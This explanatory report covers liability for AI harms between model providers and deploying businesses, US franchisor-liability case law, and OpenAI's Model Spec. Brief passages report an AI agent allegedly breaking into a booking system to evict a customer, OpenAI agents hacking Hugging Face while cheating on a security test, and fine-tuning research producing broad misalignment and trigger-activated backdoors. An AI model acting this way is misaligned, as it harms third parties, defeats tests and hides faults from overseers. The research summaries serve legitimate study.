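# Sharing responsibility for AI harms between model providers and the businesses that configure their models

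## What does each party do when a business configures another company's AI model?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text, using patterns learned from an enormous quantity of writing. Many models now also work as agents, carrying out tasks such as booking, buying and sending email. Few companies train the leading models, but far more businesses adapt those models to their own trade and offer them to customers or staff, for example as a bank's help line, a clinic's booking assistant or a city's guide to its own regulations. When such a service harms someone, a court may have to decide whether the company that trained the model should pay, or the business that adapted it, or both.

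American courts have long dealt with a similar arrangement in franchising, where one company owns the brand and another runs the restaurant. They mostly ask how much control the brand owner had over the restaurant operator. Whether that test suits AI depends on what each company does to the model, and on which of them can see or stop what the model does afterwards.

### The parties

The provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains a model and supplies it to others. The deployer is the business that configures the model and puts it to use. Configuration is anything the deployer does to shape the model's behaviour, such as writing instructions, connecting tools and data sources, changing settings or training the model further. The end user asks the model questions or gives it tasks.

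Suppose a pharmacy chain builds an assistant on a provider's model to answer questions about medicines. The chain is the deployer, and a woman who asks about her father's blood-pressure tablets is the end user. If the answer is wrong and her father takes two drugs that are unsafe together, he gets hurt, though he never saw the assistant, accepted anyone's terms or chose either company. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a case that also involved an outsider. An Australian wanted a place in a fitness class that was already full, so he gave the job to his AI agent. It allegedly broke into the class's booking system and removed another customer to make room for him.

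Srinivasan (2026) observes that most discussion of AI liability assumes a chain of developer, deployer and user. A California statute in force since January 2026 follows the same pattern, covering anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system. Real chains can be longer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes several deployers working on one model, in sequence or in parallel, and a cloud company often runs the machines. Terms also vary by jurisdiction. American bills usually call the provider a "developer", while European law defines "provider" more broadly and can include a business that sells a system under its own name but builds it on someone else's model.

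Each party's knowledge matches the part of the work it does. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, developers know their models' limits and usual failures but not how anyone will use them, whereas deployers, who are often smaller and less technically able, customise the models in the settings where harm occurs. The pharmacy chain knows which customers are elderly and which questions come up at the counter, but it probably doesn't know how often the model makes up a dose.

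### From a page of instructions to a private copy

The lightest kind of configuration is a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the deployer writes and the model receives before any user's message. The pharmacy might tell the model to discuss only medicines sold in its shops, to use plain English and to send anyone with chest pain to an emergency room. These instructions don't change the model itself. The provider's machines still handle every request, so the provider can usually see the traffic, block some of it and, as a last resort, close the account. OpenAI states in its developer documentation that by default it keeps logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days to detect abuse, or longer if the law requires it or it is necessary to prevent harm.

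How much the provider can see depends partly on its agreement with the business. Some customers get approval for "zero data retention", under which OpenAI keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request, except for suspected images of child sexual abuse. Automated safety checks still run. But OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks show only across several interactions, and that the checks compatible with zero retention had looked at each interaction separately. The company's remedy is software that searches for patterns across related interactions and passes on only the type and severity of a problem, not the content. A pharmacy with this arrangement could investigate a bad answer in its own records, but the provider would know little more than that an alert had gone off.

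Instructions narrow what a model is likely to do without settling it. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which the city launched in 2024 to advise businesses, told owners that they could take a cut of workers' tips and could fire employees for reporting sexual harassment. As Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, points out, nobody at City Hall had written code telling it to give those answers. Protective instructions have limits too. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 72 models 270 harmful orders for a simulated hospital robot, and on average the models' responses breached medical ethics 54.4% of the time. When the researchers added a protective prompt to the worst performers, the rate fell only modestly. So a deployer can write a sensible system prompt and still get an answer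 that it tried to rule out. (Providers publish rules on how their models should treat a deployer's instructions, which bear on who is really in charge.)

Connecting tools and data carries more risk, because a mistake can now lead to an action. The deployer might let the model read a stock list or a patient's prescription history, send messages, or place orders. The deployer chooses what the model can access and whether a person must approve each step. The provider still sees the text going in and out of the model, subject to the same retention terms, but it doesn't run the pharmacy's database and can't tell that the interaction warnings in it are two years old. OpenAI warns that data sent to a third company's tool falls under that company's retention policy. Only the deployer can revoke a password it has shared, though the provider can cut off the model.

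An agent's steps are unpredictable because, given a goal and several tools, it works out its own sequence. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Farrar interviewed, describes one agent distributing work to thousands of others until no human can easily reconstruct who did what. Putting a single company in charge of everything does not solve this problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents surprised their creators by getting onto the internet and hacking the software platform Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security test.

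Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The deployer supplies examples of the behaviour it wants, such as several thousand sample answers written by pharmacists, and further training on them adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. If the deployer uses a fine-tuning service run by the provider or a cloud company, the host keeps a good deal of control. Microsoft screens the training data and fails the job if it finds too much harmful content, then tests the finished model before the customer can deploy it. On one of its hosted services, Microsoft reserves the fine-tuned model for that customer's use but doesn't let the customer download it. OpenAI doesn't offer zero data retention for fine-tuning, so it keeps the data until someone deletes it.

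The host can also stop letting customers fine-tune its models. OpenAI stopped offering self-service fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and from January 6, 2027, existing customers won't be able to start new fine-tuning jobs either. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires the base model.

Fine-tuning a model for one task can change its behavior on others in ways that are hard to foresee. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an unmentioned security flaw. The new model wrote insecure code, but it also gave malicious or extreme replies to 20% of a set of ordinary questions unrelated to code. The original model gave no such replies. The effect did not appear when the examples made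 clear that the user had asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching. The researchers also produced models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a specific word. A safety test without the trigger could easily miss the problem.

A sensible pharmacy would not train on deliberately bad examples, so these results are better evidence of how far a small change can spread than of how often it will. Results with harmless data are mixed. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on material such as school maths problems and true-or-false reading questions. By the end of training, one had become more harmful on average, two were about where they had started and one had improved. Even these results are uncertain because the automated judge marked many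 meaningless one-letter answers as unsafe, so a deployer may struggle to tell whether its own fine-tuning did damage.

The deployer has the most control when it downloads the model's weights and runs the model on its own machines. Only some providers publish weights. Once they do, the deployer can change anything about the model, including the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, and no one screens the new training data or tests the result unless the deployer does. The provider cannot see the conversations or shut the model off. It may have licence terms it can enforce, but only if it learns of a breach.

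Medical models from the same family can differ widely in safety. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) put 1,100 risky medical questions, on subjects such as overdoses and drug interactions, to a range of models and had another model grade the answers. A small model from Llama, a family whose weights Meta publishes, gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the questions. Two medical versions from the same family gave unsafe answers to 61.2% and 4.8%. Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and found no significant safety benefit overall. A pharmacy that chose a "medical" model could not tell from the label how safe it was, and whoever did the medical training would be one more party between the pharmacy and the original provider.

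Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) write in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that developers who modify a model may lack the access or information to spot the risks they have added, and that the model's original developer cannot predict every modification. They note that the danger may be greater when the original model is highly capable or its weights are public.

### What the law calls these things

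Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone who was owed that care, as when a shopkeeper mops the floor without putting out a sign and a customer slips. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit suggests in *Agentic AI Part II* that courts may look at how carefully a company chose its AI vendor. They may also look at how the provider tested the model before selling it. An injured person doesn't always need to show how an AI system works internally to prove negligence. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone.

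Product liability concerns defects in products rather than the maker's conduct. If a kettle's handle comes off and scalds its owner, the cause may be a bad weld on that one kettle, a weak handle design shared by every kettle of that model, or a leaflet that failed to mention the danger of overfilling. For a bad weld, American law generally makes the manufacturer pay however careful it was (strict liability). For weak designs and missing warnings, courts often apply a test much closer to negligence. How much of this law applies to AI is disputed. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that under current law, courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable if the courts regard AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

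A party is directly liable for its own wrong or its own defective product. It is vicariously liable when it must answer for someone else's wrong because of their relationship, even if it was not at fault itself. For example, if a pizza driver runs into a cyclist while making deliveries, his employer is vicariously liable to compensate the cyclist because the driver was an employee doing his job. If the employer also sent him out in a van it knew had failing brakes, it is directly liable as well. The two claims require different proof, because vicarious liability depends on the employer's relationship with the driver, while direct liability depends on what the employer itself did.

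Joint and several liability can apply when more than one wrongdoer causes a harm. Suppose two careless drivers collide and injure a pedestrian, who loses $100,000, and a court puts 80% of the blame on one driver and 20% on the other. Under the full rule, the pedestrian can collect the whole $100,000 from either driver, who must then try to recover the other's share. If the driver with the 80% share is bankrupt, the other driver bears the entire loss. Many American states have limited the rule for that reason, and in those states the pedestrian may have to bear the bankrupt driver's share.

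An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. For example, a band hiring a hall might promise the owner that it will pay any claim arising from the concert. If a loudspeaker falls on a listener, she can still sue the owner because she never agreed to that promise, and the band must then cover the owner's loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about AI contracts, which divide losses between the deployer and the provider but do not bind the person harmed.

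### When both have contributed

In the example of the father and his tablets, suppose that training left the model with a tendency to answer confidently when it lacks information, and that the pharmacy connected it to an out-of-date list of drug interactions. The pharmacy also wanted fewer calls to its staff, so it told the model not to refer customers to a pharmacist unless they asked. A more cautious model, a better system prompt or a current list might have prevented the harm. The father could plead negligence against both companies and perhaps a product claim against the provider, and each company would argue that the other contributed to the harm.

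Proving each company's part in a harm is expensive. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) considers a chain in which one company supplies training data, a second trains the model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth deploys it, and concludes that existing law makes each one's contribution to a harm difficult to prove. Linking a particular harmful answer to a particular design choice requires at least experts who can test how the model's outputs vary with its inputs, and preferably access to the companies' private systems. It may also be that neither the model provider nor the business that configured the model foresaw the answer. Herbosch, in *Liability for AI Agents*, distinguishes AI from older software by outcomes that developers and deployers cannot fully anticipate.

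The uncertainty became a political matter in October 2026. The Trump administration had rejected new safety rules and chosen to rely on the threat of lawsuits, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told Congress that the best guarantee of safety was to make "the creators" liable for what they build. Eastland (2026) reported for Bloomberg, in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, that few precedents settle who pays for the damage a rogue agent does, or how careful a company must be in developing one. She wrote that responsibility is harder to assign because both the developer and the deployer shape a model's behaviour. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, told her it was "unsettled" whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for the instructions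 they give. Making "the creators" liable doesn't help much in the pharmacy's case, because two companies created what the customer used.

There may also be cases where nobody is liable. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), which summarises the Bloomberg report, notes that the main American hacking statute requires proof of intent. Intent is hard to prove when an agent acts by itself. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that current law might hold nobody liable even when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it. Members of Congress have proposed bills on this issue. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) reports that the gaps remained as of early December 2026, especially for the companies that develop the models.

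## When is a franchisor liable for harm done by its franchisee?

In a franchise, one company (the franchisor) licenses its name and business methods to another (the franchisee), which owns and runs a local outlet. When a pizza franchisee's delivery driver hits a motorcyclist, the franchisee is vicariously liable as the driver's employer. But a small local company may not be able to pay damages for a serious injury, so the motorcyclist will probably sue the franchisor as well. American courts have been deciding such claims since the 1960s, and they disagree about how closely the franchisor's control must relate to the cause of the harm.

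### Why franchisors write so many rules

Chains such as Arby's and McDonald's use an arrangement usually called business-format franchising. The franchisee gets the brand, recipes, methods, training and a building design, and promises to follow them. The franchisor can grow without paying for thousands of outlets or managing them, and the franchisee opens with customers who already know the name. In return, the franchisee pays the franchisor. In *Kerl v. Dennis Rasmussen, Inc.* (Supreme Court of Wisconsin, 2004), for example, the operator of an Arby's restaurant had agreed to pay $32,500 at the start and then 3.5% of its gross sales.

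Customers expect the same food at every Arby's, and a dirty kitchen at one makes them trust the others less, so franchisors have a business reason to supervise their franchisees. Trademark law gives them a legal reason too. Under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, a company that licenses its mark must monitor the quality of what others sell under it. If it exercises too little control, a court may find that it has abandoned the mark, as the Supreme Court of California noted in *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza* (2014). A franchisor that tried to avoid liability by leaving its franchisees alone would therefore put its brand at risk.

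Courts accept that policing a trademark shouldn't by itself make the owner liable for its licensees' accidents. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin quoted an older federal ruling that the Lanham Act was not meant to create "a federal law of agency". It is harder to say when a franchisor's control goes beyond protecting its brand and amounts to running the franchisee's business.

### The whole business, or the part that caused the harm

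Vicarious liability grew out of the relationship between master and servant, in which the master directs how the work is done. A householder who hires a roofing firm leaves the method to the roofers and normally isn't liable if they drop a tile. Holding employers liable also makes practical sense, because they can train and discipline the people who cause accidents and can usually bear or insure the loss better than those people can. A franchisee is not clearly an employee or an independent contractor. It pays the franchisor instead of drawing a wage, owns its business and hires its own staff, but it may have to follow a manual more detailed than anything an ordinary employee sees.

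Under the general control test, a court looks at the relationship as a whole and asks whether the franchisor controls, or has the right to control, the franchisee's day-to-day operations. If so, the franchisee is the franchisor's agent, and the franchisor is liable for wrongs committed in running the business, even if no rule in the manual covered them. An early example is *Nichols v. Arthur Murray* (1967), which the Supreme Court of California later reviewed. A customer had paid in advance for dancing lessons that she never received. The franchisor had kept control over the studio's hiring, its minimum prices and the lender that financed its students, among other things, and the court held the franchisor responsible for the studio's contracts.

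Delaware's supreme court gave the test its best-known wording in 1978, in a case about a Hilton hotel. It held that an agency relationship exists when the agreement "goes beyond the stage of setting standards" and lets the franchisor control daily operations. In *Miller v. McDonald's Corp* (1997), the Court of Appeals of Oregon explained the distinction by comparing the Hilton case with one about a Shell petrol station. Shell required the dealer to do repairs in a workmanlike manner with first-class parts, but let him decide how. Hilton issued a manual on cleaning rooms, taking bookings, buying food and many other tasks. A jury could therefore find that Hilton had kept control of the hotel, whereas Shell had only set standards.

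Franchisors' lawyers objected that every well-run chain would fail such a test. In *Caught Between Scylla and Charybdis*, a 2013 article, Wolf and Schepler mock the reasoning that a company which controls the colour of the walls must also answer for its franchisees' wrongs. They describe a shift, beginning in the 1990s, to the specific control test, under which a court asks only whether the franchisor controlled, or had the right to control, the daily running of the particular activity that caused the harm. Courts often call this activity the "instrumentality". If an intruder attacks a motel guest, for example, the court considers who controlled the motel's security, not who chose its carpets. The highest court of Massachusetts described this test as the majority approach when it adopted it in 2013.

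The fullest defence of the specific control test came in a lawsuit over a murder. In June 1999, Harvey Pierce, a county jail inmate on work release, was employed at an Arby's restaurant in Madison, Wisconsin. One afternoon he left work without permission, crossed the street to a Wal-Mart car park and waited for his former girlfriend, Robin Kerl, and her fiancé, David Jones, who both worked at the store. He shot them both and then killed himself. Jones died, and Kerl was permanently disabled. Kerl and Jones's estate sued the franchisee for failing to supervise Pierce, and argued that Arby's, as franchisor, was vicariously liable for that failure.

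Arby's had a lot of general control over the restaurant. The franchisee had to run it "strictly in conformity" with the company's manual, buy from approved suppliers, and meet specifications for the building, equipment, uniforms and packaging. Arby's could inspect the premises, test the food, and end the licence if the franchisee broke the agreement and didn't fix the breach within ten days. But its rules on staff were broad. The franchisee had to hire enough qualified and courteous people and supervise them properly, someone in charge had to attend a management seminar, and the manual gave some guidelines on hiring and supervision. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin held that none of this gave Arby's control over the supervision of employees. Arby's couldn't have stepped in to manage Pierce, and its power to end the licence didn't allow it to run the restaurant.

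Justice Diane Sykes, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that if ordinary brand standards counted as control, franchisors would almost always be liable for what their franchisees did. She also thought that a contract full of standards suggested a lack of control, since a company that ran its outlets day to day would have less need to write detailed standards. She doubted that liability without fault would improve safety much where the franchisor was far away and supervised nobody.

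Her point about safety is her strongest, because it ties liability to the ability to prevent harm. It fits Kerl well, because it is hard to imagine a rule in a restaurant manual that would have stopped Pierce. It fits less well where the franchisor dictated the practice that caused the harm, since the franchisor could have prevented that harm by writing a better rule.

### Two motorcyclists and one pizza company

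The choice of test can decide a case, and two collisions with Domino's delivery drivers come close to proving it.

In July 2016, Steven Morris was delivering pizzas in Pennsylvania for Robizza, Inc., a Domino's franchisee, when he turned left and collided with Clarence Coryell's motorcycle. After ten operations on Coryell's leg, amputation still seemed the most likely way to manage his pain. Robizza's contract with Domino's described the companies as independent contractors, and Domino's disclaimed liability for damage done by Robizza's employees while making deliveries. Witnesses testified that Robizza's owner alone hired, trained, scheduled and paid the staff, and that Domino's visited for about an hour three to five times a year.

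Coryell and his wife responded by pointing to fifty pages of operating standards. Domino's had issued them that same month, almost ten years after Robizza signed its contract, and could change them without Robizza's agreement. According to the Superior Court of Pennsylvania in *Coryell v. Morris* (2025), the standards covered the length of employees' fingernails, the size of their jewellery, the amount of cash drivers could carry and the number of telephones and clocks in the store. Drivers could not carry mace. Staff had to apologise to customers who complained and give them something extra. Domino's could inspect without notice, and Robizza could lose its franchise for a violation.

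The jury found that Domino's exercised, or had the right to exercise, enough control to be vicariously liable for $2,109,553. A divided panel of the appeals court threw out the verdict, but nine of the court's judges then reheard the case together (*en banc*) and reinstated the verdict in January 2025, with one dissent. They held that the franchise agreement and standards left Robizza "practically no discretion" over its daily operations and went well beyond protecting the quality of the pizza. None of the rules they listed governed how to make a left turn, but the general control test didn't require such a rule. Pennsylvania's highest court declined to review the decision in September 2025, according to the U.S. Chamber (2025), a business lobby that had urged it to take the case. The ruling therefore remains in force, though the higher court hasn't endorsed its reasoning.

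Alfred Viado had a similar accident in Oregon in 2005, when his motorcycle collided with a car whose driver was delivering for another Domino's franchisee, Zzeeks Pizza & Wingz. He sued Domino's and lost. In *Viado v. Domino's Pizza, LLC* (2009), the Court of Appeals of Oregon agreed that a jury could find that Domino's had enough control over Zzeeks's daily operations to make Zzeeks its agent. But the court held that no reasonable juror could call Zzeeks an employee, because it paid Domino's 5.5% of its sales, developed its own site and could sell its business. Under Oregon law, a company is normally liable for physical injuries caused by an agent that isn't its employee only if it had the right to control the details of the conduct that caused the injury, which in this case was the driving.

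Viado's lawyers listed eighteen controls that Domino's had over deliveries. Drivers had to be at least 18 years old, with no more than two traffic violations in two years. They had to wear seat belts and could not use a hand-held phone while driving. They had to leave the store within sixty seconds of getting a pizza and deliver it within nine minutes. The court admitted that the case was close but held that these rules did not amount to control over how the drivers drove. Domino's had not, for example, prescribed the route.

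The distinction is slight, because a nine-minute limit probably affects how someone drives at least as much as a prescribed route would. Both courts thought that Domino's kept a great deal of control over its franchisees, but they disagreed about whether it had to control the driving itself to be liable. The Pennsylvania judges acknowledged this difference, writing that Oregon's approach was "not the law in Pennsylvania".

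Procedure explains some of the difference. The Oregon judge ended Viado's case before trial by granting summary judgment, which a court may do when no reasonable jury could find for the other side. In Pennsylvania a jury had already decided, and appeals courts are reluctant to overturn a verdict. But the jurors could reach that verdict only because the law let them consider the evidence about the fingernails and the clocks.

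Courts have split in other delivery cases. A Florida appeals court upheld a jury's finding against Domino's in 2018. *2025 Judicial Update* (Perkins, Mondragon and colleagues, 2025) reports that Domino's avoided liability in Kentucky in 2024, even though it had set the delivery area and minimum standards for hiring and training drivers. Whether a person injured by a Domino's driver has a good claim against the franchisor may therefore depend on the state.

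The specific control test doesn't always protect the franchisor. In *Miller*, a woman bit into a heart-shaped sapphire in a Big Mac. The trial judge dismissed her claim against McDonald's because 3K Restaurants owned and ran the outlet. The Court of Appeals of Oregon reversed. 3K had to use "only those methods of food handling and preparation" that McDonald's designated, and McDonald's sent inspectors to check. A jury could therefore find that McDonald's had the right to control the specific part of the business that caused the harm. The same court ruled against Viado twelve years later because Domino's had said much about delivery drivers but little about how they should physically drive.

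Other courts might not have let the sapphire case go to a jury. In *Kerl*, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin approved of *Miller*'s focus on food handling, but thought the decision conflicted with the prevailing rule that setting written standards does not amount to control. The Wisconsin Law Journal's *Vicarious Liability Case Analysis* (2004) concluded that *Kerl* had made it much less likely that a fast-food franchisor would be vicariously liable for defective food. In Georgia in 2000, a customer who caught hepatitis A from food at a franchised restaurant lost to the franchisor, even though the franchisor set mandatory standards for preparing food. Buchalter's *Martinez v. Freddy's Frozen Custard* (2025) reports that a man who said he had broken a tooth on a foreign object in a franchised hamburger also lost, on claims that included negligence, in a federal court in Texas in May 2025.

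Courts must decide whether to look at the whole business or only at the harmful activity, and then whether a detailed written method amounts to control of that activity or merely to a standard. The specific control test resolves only the first question. The courts in *Kerl* and *Miller* both looked only at the harmful activity but still treated detailed instructions differently.

### Rights on paper and control in practice

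A right of control can support liability even if the franchisor never uses it. According to the Superior Court of Pennsylvania, if an agreement gives one company the right to control another's day-to-day performance, it doesn't matter whether the company exercised that right. Perkins and colleagues describe a 2013 case against Denny's in which the franchise agreement allowed the company to intervene deeply in a restaurant's operations. Denny's had not done so, but the court found enough in the agreement to send the question of control to a jury. Without such a rule, a franchisor could reserve wide powers and then defend itself by saying it never used them.

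Conversely, if the franchisor in practice directs things that the contract leaves to the franchisee, a court can treat that as control. So a clause calling the parties independent contractors is rarely decisive. Every court in these cases treated such a clause as evidence and then looked at what the franchisor did or could do.

The courts disagree about how much the power to end the franchise matters. The Wisconsin judges thought it gave Arby's no control over daily work, whereas the Pennsylvania judges called the threat of termination critical. The facts partly explain the disagreement. A franchisor doesn't direct how a cook is supervised just by threatening to end the contract, but if it also issues fifty pages of instructions, the franchisee will find them hard to refuse.

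Judges can also interpret the same behaviour differently, as they did in *Patterson*. In 2008, Taylor Patterson started work at a Domino's in southern California owned by a franchisee, Daniel Poff. She alleged that an assistant manager made lewd comments and groped her whenever they shared a shift. Poff had hired her, trained his managers on sexual harassment and written the store's policy on it. After she complained, he suspended the assistant manager. But a Domino's area leader, Claudia Lee, had also told Poff to "get rid of this guy". Poff testified that a franchisee who didn't "play ball" with the area leader might end up out of business.

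The trial judge ended the case in favour of Domino's. California's Court of Appeal revived it, relying on the company's detailed control over the store as a whole. In August 2014 the Supreme Court of California reversed that decision by a vote of 4 to 3 (also recorded in Cobey, Rosenthal and Lotito, *Who's in Control Here?*). The majority held that a comprehensive operating system was not enough to make a franchisor liable for harassment between a franchisee's employees. The franchisor must have kept or taken on a general right of control over matters such as hiring, supervision, discipline and dismissal. The phrase "general right of control" recalls the older test, but the majority applied it only to the part of the business that the harm came from. The majority read Lee's remark as advice. She hadn't threatened Poff, and he had investigated the complaint rather than simply firing the accused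 man.

Justice Kathryn Werdegar, dissenting, accepted most of the majority's law but disputed its reading of the facts. Lee had also wanted Poff to fire another employee, who had been delivering non-Domino's food to schools, and Poff testified that Lee "very strongly hinted" at trouble if he refused. Werdegar thought a jury should decide whether such hints amounted to control. Her point is reasonable, because a franchisee who fears for his livelihood may treat a suggestion as an order, and that pressure will not appear in the contract.

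Patterson also argued that the ruling would let franchisors escape responsibility for harms that their businesses caused, even though the franchisors could best absorb the cost. The majority replied that this argument is weaker where the franchisor didn't control the workforce and couldn't have prevented the misconduct. But it left room for some future claims by saying that a franchisor that controls the relevant operations can't escape liability merely because it never adopted a policy on the conduct.

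California courts have continued to follow this approach. Buchalter's *Borchardt v. Mr. Handyman International, LLC* (2025) describes a November 2025 appeals court decision rejecting tenants' claims over poor repairs against the franchisor of a handyman business. In August 2026 another appeals court applied *Patterson* to a Black customer's claim that an employee of a franchised Denny's had refused her service and injured her. Lathrop GPM's *California Court of Appeal Affirms Summary Judgment in Favor of Denny's Inc* reports that Denny's won because it had not hired, trained or controlled the employee. That decision adds little to the law, because the customer had no lawyer and submitted no evidence against the company's motion for summary judgment.

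In their legal advice to franchisors, Perkins and colleagues recommend controlling the final product but not dictating staff numbers or specific security measures. This advice may discourage useful supervision.

### When the customer sees only one company

Under apparent agency, a franchisor that controlled nothing relevant can still be liable if it gave the impression that the franchisee was acting for it. The franchisor must usually have given that impression by its words or conduct, and the injured person must have reasonably relied on it and been harmed as a result. Control matters only to the extent that the franchisor appeared to have it. In a 1997 case about a local broker's fraud under the estate agency brand Coldwell Banker, a California appeals court dismissed the claim of actual agency but found enough evidence of apparent agency for a trial.

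The woman who bit the sapphire raised this theory too. She had seen McDonald's signs, uniforms and packaging, and had gone to the restaurant because she trusted the company's reputation. McDonald's replied that she also had to show that it ran the other restaurants that had led her to trust it. The Court of Appeals of Oregon called this argument "at best, disingenuous", because the company had worked hard to make its franchisees' restaurants look the same as its own. A sign may have named 3K as the operator, but a jury could decide whether customers would notice it and whether one sign was enough.

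The theory generally requires the injured person to have relied on the brand. In Michigan, a woman who slipped on ice outside a Howard Johnson restaurant lost because she had no evidence that the brand led her to expect a clear pavement. An Alabama court rejected a claim against Shell where nothing suggested that the customer had chosen the petrol station because of Shell, and added that the public knows independent dealers run such stations. The theory usually doesn't help bystanders such as Coryell, who was hit by a car from Domino's and could hardly have relied on the brand.

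Promises in advertising can strengthen such a claim. In February 2026 a federal court in Missouri considered a suit by home buyers against a company that licensed local builders to use its brand, materials and software. The company's website promised homes "on time", at a "firm price", from "carefully selected" builders, but the buyers' builder never finished their house. Their contract with the builder used a template supplied by the company and stated that the builder was independent. According to Buchalter's *Temple v. Wausau Homes Incorporated* (2026), the judge left it to a jury to decide whether the builder was the company's agent, citing the company's control and the buyers' belief that they were dealing with one business. The judge also let the buyers argue that the company had been careless in choosing the builder and in keeping it on despite known financial problems. That claim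 concerned the company's own conduct, so it did not depend on whether the builder was an agent.

### The franchisor's own carelessness

A claim that the franchisor was itself negligent is easy to confuse with a vicarious liability claim, because courts consider the franchisor's control in both. In a negligence claim, control helps to show that the franchisor owed the injured person a duty of care.

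*Massage Heights Franchising, LLC v. Hagman*, which the Supreme Court of Texas decided in May 2025, concerned only this kind of direct liability. In September 2017, Mario Rubio, a therapist at a Massage Heights franchise, sexually assaulted Danette Hagman, a regular customer there since 2014. Two months earlier, another client had complained that he had assaulted her too, and the franchisee had put a report in his file. Rubio had a state licence, and his background check had shown old offences, including trespass and burglary of a vehicle, but no sexual ones.

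The jury found the franchisor, the franchisee and the other defendants negligent and awarded Hagman $1.5 million, plus $1.8 million in exemplary damages, which are meant to punish. It assigned 15% of the responsibility to the franchisor, Massage Heights, but found that the franchisee was not subject to the franchisor's control. An appeals court struck out the exemplary damages and upheld the rest. It reasoned that Massage Heights owed clients reasonable care because it dictated the details of the work, down to how therapists draped them. The court concluded that the company had breached that duty by not giving franchisees a list of offences that should disqualify a therapist.

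The Supreme Court of Texas reversed, so Hagman recovered nothing from the franchisor. A franchisor's control has to relate to the activity that caused the injury, which the court identified as hiring Rubio, so control over massages was not enough. The contract left hiring to the franchisee. Massage Heights required a state licence, interviews and a background check, but the court treated these as safety requirements, which under Texas law don't create a duty unless they unreasonably make harm more likely or more severe.

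Hagman also pointed to evidence that Massage Heights had received reports of twelve assaults at the same owner's locations. She argued that the company should have refused to contract with him or ended his franchises. The court replied that she had not put that claim to the jury, and that the company was not obliged to use its contractual powers to bypass the franchisee's right to choose its own staff.

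The judges distinguished an earlier Texas case in which a vacuum-cleaner manufacturer sold through independent distributors but required their salespeople to demonstrate the machines in customers' homes. One salesperson assaulted a customer. The manufacturer was directly liable because it had kept control over the practice that exposed the customer to danger.

*Massage Heights* applies the same narrow focus as *Kerl* to a different kind of claim, which affects how much the franchisor pays. The Texas jury was comparing Massage Heights' own fault with that of others, so it gave the company a 15% share. In *Coryell*, Domino's was vicariously liable for all of the couple's damages, even though nobody had to find it careless.

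The Texas decision also shows how much depends on whether a court describes the harmful activity as hiring or as the response to the earlier complaint about Rubio. Massage Heights had left hiring to the franchisee, but it was more involved in the response because it had introduced procedures for reporting and responding to allegations of assault. Perkins and colleagues note that in 2024 a Delaware court similarly allowed a customer's claim against another massage franchisor, Massage Envy, to go forward partly because the company kept a central store of every sexual assault report from its franchises.

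## What do the franchise tests say about a configured AI model?

No court or scholar appears to have applied the franchise cases to a company that supplies AI models, so applying them is an inference that a judge could decline to draw. Franchise lawyers have written about AI, but the International Franchise Association's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Franchising and Associated Legal Issues* (2026) concerns franchisors that bring AI into their own chains.

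The closest scholarship starts from agency law, the rules on when one party is liable for another acting on its behalf. *Acting with AI* (2026) applies the distinction between employees and independent contractors to a person who tells an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot. The user sets the goal and leaves the method to the agent, as someone hiring a contractor would, so the paper would hold the developer liable for a harmful method. That last step is more a policy choice than a consequence of agency law, because the contractor in the comparison is the software, which has no money, not the developer.

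*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) comes closer to the specific control test. It describes an AI system as a stack of layers, from the computers that run it to the records of what it did, and suggests that whoever controls a layer should be responsible when it fails. Recording the deployer as the system's owner would not by itself make the deployer responsible for layers it can't control. A court applying the franchise cases would also have to start by finding out what the provider still controls once a deployer begins using its model.

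### What the provider keeps in its hands

A franchisor controls its franchisees mainly through its manual. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is its *Model Spec* (2025), a public document about how the company wants its models to behave and whose instructions they should follow. It ranks instructions in five levels. Root rules, which come only from the document itself, override everything else. System rules come next, and only OpenAI can supply them. The "developer's" instructions rank third, the user's fourth, and guidelines last. The model may drop a guideline, such as a preference against swearing, if the context suggests it should. OpenAI uses "developer" for a business that builds on its models, such as a pharmacy chain, whereas American bills use the same word for OpenAI.

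On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company wants its models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged", although the stated purpose of root rules now puts less weight on physical harm and more on privacy and breaches of the law. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI says it writes the Spec, sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them, while businesses direct their own applications within those boundaries.

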